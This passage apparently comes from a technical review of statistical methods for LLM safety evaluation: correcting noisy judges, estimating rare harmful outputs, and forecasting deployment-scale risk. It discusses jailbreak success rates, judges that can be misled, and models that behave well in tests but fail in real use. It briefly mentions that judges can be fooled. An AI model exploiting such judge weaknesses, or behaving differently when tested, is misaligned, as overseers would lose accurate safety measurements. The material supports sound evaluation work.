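
*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for developers who only need to show that the failure rate is below a limit. The test calculates the share of answers the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty in both data sets. In the example with 1,000 answers and 200 labels, the judge would flag 13.5% of answers if the true failure rate were 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the developer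 would need the judge to flag fewer than about 10.3%.

### Getting more from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, corrects the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity and specificity:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the test set − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled set)

If a judge flags 27 of 200 labelled answers as failures where people find 20, it overestimates the failure rate by 3.5 percentage points. If it flags 13.5% of the test answers, subtracting this excess gives a corrected rate of 10%. The method works with any judge, but the labelled answers must be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the test.

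A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the test set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight falls towards zero as the judge becomes less informative, so a bad judge does little harm. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formulas give these margins for the example:

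| Method, with 200 human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight (0.55) | ±3.0 points |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only bounds on the judge's error rates. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within the bounds. The bounds are 75% credible intervals from the human-labelled set. For example, if a judge catches 18 of 20 labelled failures, the method restricts its estimated sensitivity to between about 78% and 94%.

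The restriction makes the estimate more stable but somewhat biased when the true rates lie outside the bounds. On a set of unsafe model outputs, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version with separate bounds for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Rare failures remain a problem because, at a failure rate of 0.1%, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the result about 1,000 times as much as the same error in the sensitivity.

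### How reliable safety judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and by majority vote 45% were harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general chat models given a short grading instruction. The specificities and reported rates below follow from Gao's published accuracy figures.

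| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Failure rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 3% |

The same answers could therefore lead to a reported failure rate of 3% or 53%. If a judge as insensitive as Qwen2.5-7B flagged none of 1,000 answers, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.7%. Gao did not tune the grading instruction or test any leading commercial model, so better judges may not have such low sensitivities.

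Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actual failures. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures. Precision also depends on how common failures are. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 84% on this set, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it would be 0.6% if one answer in 1,000 were a failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, reported much worse results. It collected answers from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests, sent directly and with four automated attacks. A preliminary judge screened the answers, and people then rated 6,642 flagged answers for compliance on a five-point scale. They considered only 1,437 harmful, so 78% of these flags were false.

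The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Overall accuracies were mostly between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. For the judge they examined most closely, AUROC on one model's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing the threshold for a flag could not make it reliable. Voting among the judges did not solve the problem either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

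These figures cover only contested answers. One judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the set, and the set lacked the obvious refusals that make up much of a normal test, so accuracy across all answers would probably be higher. The design also can't show how many failures the preliminary judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it passed. However, contested answers largely determine a reported attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack that had appeared best became the worst after correcting for precision.

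Judges did better in several smaller checks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers. Of its 14 errors, 13 were missed failures, giving a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99%. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), by contrast, the judge's flags were less reliable than its passes. People relabelled 11% of the flagged answers as safe but disagreed with fewer than 2% of the passes.

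The definition of a judge's error rate needs checking before the rate is used in a correction formula. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a judge's false negative rate as 9.6%, but this is 26 missed failures divided by all 270 answers. The correction requires dividing by the number of failures instead, which gives a rate of about 13%.

Automated judges can also be misled into passing harmful answers, so a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may still be unreliable when someone is trying to influence its verdict.

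### When the judge's accuracy changes

The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of answers in Gao's study but performed close to chance in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. The selection of contested answers explains part of the gap. Gao's study also used answers from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate the classifier, while the audit used other models and attacks. Even within the audit, the classifier's accuracy on answers to direct requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

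If a shift changes how common failures are but not the judge's sensitivity or specificity, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works but prediction-powered inference does not. If the evaluator in the earlier example had filled half the labelled set with failures, the share of labelled answers the judge flagged would have been 2.5 percentage points too low instead of 3.5 too high. Prediction-powered inference would then have put the failure rate at 16% instead of 10%.

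If the sensitivity or specificity changes, neither method is safe without new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their raw labels put Gemma about 12 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models widened this false gap to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

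These were tests of factual accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same for safety failures. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is small for a weak judge, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity separately for each model, with an interval, and weakening the conclusion if it is low or differs between models. A developer who tests a new model should therefore have people label some of that model's answers. Labels for separate topics also help. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian models for assessing judges whose biases depend on the type of answer or subject.

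### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people often disagree about what counts as a failure. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each flag 10% of answers, they would agree on 82% of all answers by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa is therefore only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

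Agreement between human labellers depends heavily on the subject. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, labellers disputed 27% of 525 prompt-answer pairs, and the average kappa was 0.31. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts chosen because they were borderline. A judge can match one labeller better than labellers match each other. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two labellers marked 161 and 103 of the same pairs as harmful, and the judge marked 163. The failure rate calculated from the judge's labels is almost exactly right by the first labeller's standard but 58% too high by the second's.

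An automated judge can agree closely with a human when the question is narrow. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human labeller on whether each of 185 answers gave practically useful harmful content. But with only one labeller, the result can't show whether other people would have judged the answers the same way.

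If labellers disagree about what counts as a failure, collecting more labels won't resolve the disagreement. The evaluator has to choose a standard beforehand, such as the majority vote of three trained people applying a written rule, and make it part of the estimand. Reporting the failure rate under both the strictest and the most lenient labeller then shows how much the result depends on that choice.

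### Checking the flags

Requiring several flagged answers before counting an attack on a request as successful can reduce false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues found that this makes evaluations more reliable. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flag is correct rises from 22% with one flag to 92% with ten. However, errors on the same request often share a cause, so ten flags may repeat one mistake. The rule is also unsuitable for rare failures, because it discards those that occur only once in many attempts.

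Human review of every flagged answer works better for rare failures. In the example of 100,000 answers, reviewers would read 1,089 flagged answers and confirm 90 failures. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 100 failures, or 0.1%, with a margin of about ±0.02 percentage points if the sensitivity is known. The earlier correction used nearly as many human labels and had a margin of ±0.7 percentage points. Errors in the judge's assumed accuracy also affect this estimate much less. If the sensitivity were really 70%, the estimate would rise only to 0.13%.

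The reviewers must be accurate, since they see far more false alarms than failures. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 999 false alarms, the estimated failure rate would be 0.16%. Having a second reviewer independently check each apparent failure reduces this error, unless the same features of an answer mislead both reviewers.

Reviewing flagged answers can't reveal the failures that the judge missed. Checking a random sample of passed answers helps little when failures are rare, since finding none in 1,000 still leaves the usual upper bound of 0.30% on the failure rate among passed answers. Testing the judge on known failures is more efficient if people found them without its help and they resemble the failures the new model would produce. The same checks matter for the many judge-based methods for estimating very rare failures, and for studies that grade real conversations automatically.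 When there are only 1,000 answers and the judge flagged none, the developer can avoid most of these problems by having people read them all.

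## Estimating failures too rare to see by ordinary sampling

Having people read all 1,000 answers removes most judge errors, but it can't show what the model would have written if sampled again. If a prompt has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers contains no failures 95% of the time. Estimating a probability this small to within about 20% takes around 100 observed failures, or about a million answers to a single prompt. Several newer methods need far fewer answers because they also use the model's token probabilities or internal states.

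### What 10,000 answers per request reveal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour evaluators miss when they collect only one answer per request. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak. For each request they collected one answer with the model always choosing the most likely token, then 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

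| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B with few answers per request, but on more requests with 1,000.

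With this many answers, even very rare judge errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of the requests. The same judge flagged only 18% of the requests for Olmo, so its false alarms are probably rarer than one in 10,000. But Llama's acceptable answers may be harder to judge than Olmo's, so the 74% figure could be too high.

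### Importance sampling

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first set out the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a random prompt would make a model produce one particular token if the model always took its top-scoring token. Most later work fixes the prompt and studies how the answer varies across random samples. Importance sampling, a long-established statistical method, applies to both versions.

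Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives the answer x to a fixed prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if not. Let q(x) be the probability of the same answer under a variant of the model that fails more often. Such variants exist for many models. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P(failure) = Σ_x p(x) h(x) = Σ_x q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

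The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the variant, in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x). The evaluator therefore draws n answers from the variant and calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) h(x_i)

To weight an answer, the evaluator computes each token's probability under both models and multiplies the ratios together. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true probability, as long as the variant can produce every failure that the original model can.

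Suppose the variant gives 500 answers, of which 250 are failures with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is

(1/500) × 250 × 0.0002 = 0.0001

If all 250 failures had the same weight, the standard error would be 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million answers to match that. Real weights vary, so the actual reduction in the number of answers needed is much smaller.

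### How a few huge weights ruin the estimate

Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 0.00005. It can comply straight away or open with a refusal and then comply. The variant complies straight away in half of its answers, so each of those failures has a weight of 0.00005/0.5 = 0.0001. It opens with a refusal and then complies in only one in a million answers, so each of those failures has a weight of 0.00005/0.000001 = 50.

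In 1,999 out of 2,000 runs of 500 answers, none of the answers is a refusal followed by compliance, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In the remaining run, one such answer adds 50/500 = 0.1 to the estimate, making it about 1,000 times too high. The estimates average to the true value, but almost every run is wrong by a factor of two or more.

Evaluators usually check for this problem with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted failures that would carry the same information:

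ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the 1,999 runs that miss the delayed compliance, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is about 250, the best possible result. The check can't detect a kind of failure that never appeared in the sample.

Long answers make the weights less stable because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the variant does, the weight of the whole answer is about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by blending the variant's token probabilities with the original model's, and by switching back to the original after a set number of tokens, so that every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests and apply them to all requests, so the settings may suit some requests badly.

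False alarms from the judge also distort the estimate more than in ordinary sampling. If the variant refuses half the time and the original nearly always refuses, a refusal has a weight of about 2 on average. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 500 answers, it would add 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true probability in the example.

### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling, using up to 1,000 weighted answers per request, with ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers for the same accuracy, and its advantage was largest for the rarest failures. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, each tested on 20 harmless prompts.

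The evidence is weakest for the smallest probabilities, because the reference values are themselves uncertain. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for one failure runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also left out requests with no failure in the reference sample.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore tested importance sampling on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. Their method finds a separate variant for each event and doesn't need examples of the event to start from. The tests that were easiest to verify checked whether particular tokens appeared in the output. In these tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling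 for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation needed to create the variant.

Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, the margin of error that covered 95% of repeated estimates averaged a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). An estimate of 10 failures in a billion uses (10⁻⁸) could then mean anything from about 0.6 to 160. This may be precise enough to decide which failures to work on, but not to check whether a model stays under a limit of 10⁻⁸. The larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and most of the events were properties of text unrelated to safety.

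### Rewording the request

Because their estimates needed less compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without attempting a jailbreak, and estimated the failure probability for each paraphrase. Harmless rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about how to spread xenophobia, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. For Phi-4, the figures were 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.19.

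These examples show the worst of 25 paraphrases, and the tiny starting values may be too low because the estimates missed some kinds of failure. The high values are more reliable because ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer attempts.

An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore badly misstate the risk from the request. Even if Llama never failed on the other 25 wordings of the xenophobia question, its average over all 26 would be 1.1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original. As in ordinary sampling, a fixed budget usually gives a better estimate of that risk when spread over many wordings. Statistical forecasts of the worst prompt that users will send can also use these estimates.

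### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a less safe variant without weighting its answers. Their method, logit path extrapolation, blends the scores that the two models give to each possible next token:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × variant score

At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the variant. The evaluator samples answers at values of α where failures are common. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate.

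Suppose the failure rate is 40% at α = 0.6 and 4% at α = 0.7. It falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the line predicts 0.004% at α = 1. The prediction is sensitive to chance. If the 4% came from four failures in 100 answers, six failures would have raised the prediction to 0.02%, five times as high. Fitting the line to more points reduces this error, but sampling along the path cannot show whether the line stays straight where failures are too rare to observe.

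The method's main test used Qwen 3 4B and the HarmBench requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts. The test measured how well extrapolation and ordinary sampling could each separate requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. Extrapolation matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

Since AUROC measures only ranking, this result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison importance sampling drew answers directly from the variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Extrapolation's practical advantage is that it needs no long product of ratios and should work with any pass-or-fail test, including a conversation in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies.

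### Concentrating on promising partial answers

Weighted ensemble sampling takes every token from the original model and saves effort by spending more of it on partial answers that might end in failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it from physics in October 2026. A small example shows the steps:

1. Start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and let the model write the first few tokens.
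2. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose 98 look like refusals and two do not.
3. Give each group 50 places. Fifty of the refusals continue, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and copies of the other two fill 50 places, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004.
4. Let the model continue all 100, and regroup them at intervals.
5. At the end, add up the weights of the answers that are failures.

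If five of the 50 copies end in failure, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 100 answers would contain no failures 82% of the time.

Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the answers. Poor grouping makes it less precise, and the loss can be large. In one test, a small model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method ran 40 times with a budget of 14,336 samples. The table's figure for ordinary sampling is calculated from the event's probability.

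| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by internal states and then by toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while importance sampling was less efficient than ordinary sampling, so the savings that Angell and colleagues measured don't carry over to every task. Even the best version had a standard deviation larger than the probability it was estimating, and its average came close to the right value only because it was taken over 40 runs.

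On three StrongREJECT requests, the weighted ensemble's average estimates for Llama 3.1 8B were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling. These failures were not very rare. With the same budget of 1,024 answers, ordinary sampling would find about 27, 39 and 3 failures on the three requests.

The weighted ensemble has its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in steps and reused the old samples. Importance sampling's error grew from 3% to 58%, because the variant had seldom produced the stories that now counted as toxic. With good grouping, the weighted ensemble's error stayed below 4%. Developers who expect to revise their rules about harmful answers could therefore relabel their existing samples instead of collecting new ones.

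In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from a complete answer, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They accept or reject each rewrite by a rule that favours answers with unusual scores, and later correct for this bias. They tested the method on another small story model, using reading difficulty and the probability of the text as scores. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found no examples.

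### Sampling internal states

In its paper, ARC also looked for methods that work when nobody can find an example of the failure. It had in mind models that behave well in training and tests and fail only in real use. One example in the paper is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

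One such method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, for many random prompts. It splits each state into two parts and recombines every first part with every other part. This turns 10,000 recorded states into 100 million artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would lead to the target token. It assumes that the two parts vary independently.

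Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers to test several methods of estimating token probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once. Importance sampling over prompts gave the best results, but it often estimated a probability of zero, which the scoring rule penalises infinitely. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

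Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without this adjustment and added one of their own, based on adaptive multilevel splitting. This technique writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones:

P(event) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level)

Their version starts from a population of internal states and scores each one by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards the low-scoring states, copies the others to refill the population and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a state's score below the current level. If a tenth of the states pass each of nine levels, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹, even though each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten.

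Importance sampling over prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Multilevel splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition beat it when underestimates counted much more, as they usually do in safety decisions.

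Both methods can produce internal states that no real text would cause, and nobody has shown that they work on large models or whole answers. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Main test | Saving over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Internal states and token probabilities, plus a variant that fails more | 313 harmful requests, five models | 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
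| Importance sampling with a variant for each event (Yang and colleagues) | The model's weights | Over 300 text events, two small models | Over 800 times less computing for some events below 10⁻⁷ |
| Path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Scores for every possible token, plus a variant that fails more | HarmBench requests, one model | Up to 30 times fewer answers for ranking prompts |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers, and preferably internal states | Toxic stories and harmful requests, three models | About 2 times on one story prompt |
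| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal states | Single tokens, three tiny models | Not directly comparable |

Most outside evaluators of commercial models lack this access, so the developer would have to grant it or run the methods itself. None of these tests used a leading commercial model or an agent. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to long conversations and to models that reason before they answer. The weight then includes the ratio for every token of reasoning and every turn, which makes huge weights more likely.

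### Proven lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on a model's failure probability. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token, so multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching any point. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers would give the exact failure probability, but there are too many possible answers to check. Even ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences.

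Their program therefore searches only part of the tree. It uses the branches' probabilities and the model's internal state to follow those that seem most likely to lead to harm. When a partial answer already counts as harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops following that branch. Since the branches don't overlap, the total can't exceed the true failure probability. Poor guidance makes the total smaller, but it is still a valid lower bound. If the search finds three harmful branches with probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, the model fails with a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻⁷.

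In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, sampling at a temperature of 1 from the ten most likely tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling and the search each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, and its Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability ran from 0 to 5.2%. The search proved that the probability was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. If users sent this request ten million times, the expected number of failures would be at least four. For a similar request to Phi-4, the search proved a lower bound of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to matter in practice.

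The proof depends on the definition of harm. In these tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, even in a warning. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but a judge that assesses the whole answer may not.

### Estimates, confidence bounds and proofs

These methods produce different kinds of results, so evaluators should state which kind they are reporting. They all assume the judge is right.

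| Result | What it guarantees | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | The average over many repeated runs equals the true probability | A single run can be far too low and show no sign of it |
| 95% upper confidence bound | The true probability is above the bound in at most 5% of repeated tests | The test may be one of the 5%, or its trials may not be independent |
| Proven lower bound | The true probability is never below the bound | It may be far below the true probability |

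Path extrapolation gives none of these guarantees, because its accuracy depends on the line staying straight.

A proven lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, if the bound is above the level the developer considers acceptable, but it can't show that the model is safe, because the unexplored branches could contain any number of further failures. In the Llama test, the true failure probability could be 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ or 5%, and the proof would hold either way. In principle, the same search could prove an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers it finds and subtracting the total from 1. But harmless answers can be worded in so many ways that a search covers very little of their total probability. If it covered 1%, the proven upper bound would be 99%.

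A low estimate from importance sampling is also weak evidence of safety, since the variant may never produce some of the original model's failures. For those failures, the developer still has to rely on answers from the original model. If 10,000 answers sampled from the original model on a prompt contain no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.03%, even if importance sampling estimates it at one in a billion.

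## Extrapolating from a test set to deployment scale

Users send far more prompts than any test contains, and some will be riskier than every prompt in the test. Even exact failure probabilities for 1,000 test prompts therefore don't show how high the failure probability will be for the riskiest of a million prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to forecast that probability from the riskiest prompts in a small sample.

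The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-year flood from a much shorter record of river levels.

### How the forecast works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts at random and estimate the failure probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
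3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the survival probability S, the share of all prompts that score at least as high. For the i-th highest score, this is about i/m.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

A failure probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.9 has a score of 2.25. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 1, so extending the line never gives a probability above 1.

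Prompts with an estimated probability of zero have no usable score. A developer who samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts and never sees the behaviour therefore has no scores to fit. The developer must first sample more answers or use token probabilities to get estimates above zero for at least ten prompts.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n reaches, so that S = 1/n at that score. Then

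ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints the second equation with −b in place of +b, which is a sign slip. Converting the score back to a probability gives a power law:

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

The exponent 1/a is negative, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a failure probability of 0.001 and the exponent is −0.25. For 100,000 prompts, −ln p falls from 6.91 to 6.91 × 100^(−0.25) = 2.18, so the forecast failure probability of the worst prompt is e^(−2.18), or about 0.11.

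| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Forecast failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 3.88 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2.18 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.23 | 0.29 |

This forecast is sensitive to the slope. With only ten points, the exponent can easily be a third too large or too small, which would change the forecast for 100,000 prompts to 0.23 or 0.04. Chance also affects which prompts users send, so even if the line were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a failure probability between 0.06 and 0.35 in 90% of deployments.

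### Why the tail might be straight

Under a theorem in extreme value theory, the maximum of a large sample follows a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution in fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose log survival is close to a straight line at high values, and call their forecast the Gumbel-tail method. They support this choice with a loose analogy to the power laws relating a model's training loss to the computing power used, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts perform.

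The theorem does not guarantee that log survival follows a straight line over a long range. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the maxima of normally distributed scores also tend towards the Gumbel type, yet the log survival of a normal distribution keeps bending downwards. A line through ten points would then overestimate the risk, and the error would grow the further the line was extrapolated.

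### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities. The last column below continues the example under the assumption that the line describes all the prompts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | The highest failure probability among n prompts | 0.11 for 100,000 prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold | About 1 in 10 million above 0.5 |
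| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if each of n prompts gets one answer | 65% for 100,000 prompts |

The formula for aggregate risk is the earlier one for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each prompt:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Worst-prompt risk matters most when an attacker can find that prompt and reuse it. Behaviour frequency measures how common reliably dangerous prompts are. Aggregate risk matters when a single failure would be catastrophic.

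Aggregate risk can be high even if the model rarely fails on any one prompt. In the example, a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would show no failures 99% of the time. The same model would probably fail at least once in 100,000 uses.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues forecast whether models would give instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not gone through safety training. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared these forecasts with the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

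The paper compares the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the sample, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast of the extremes. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
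| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

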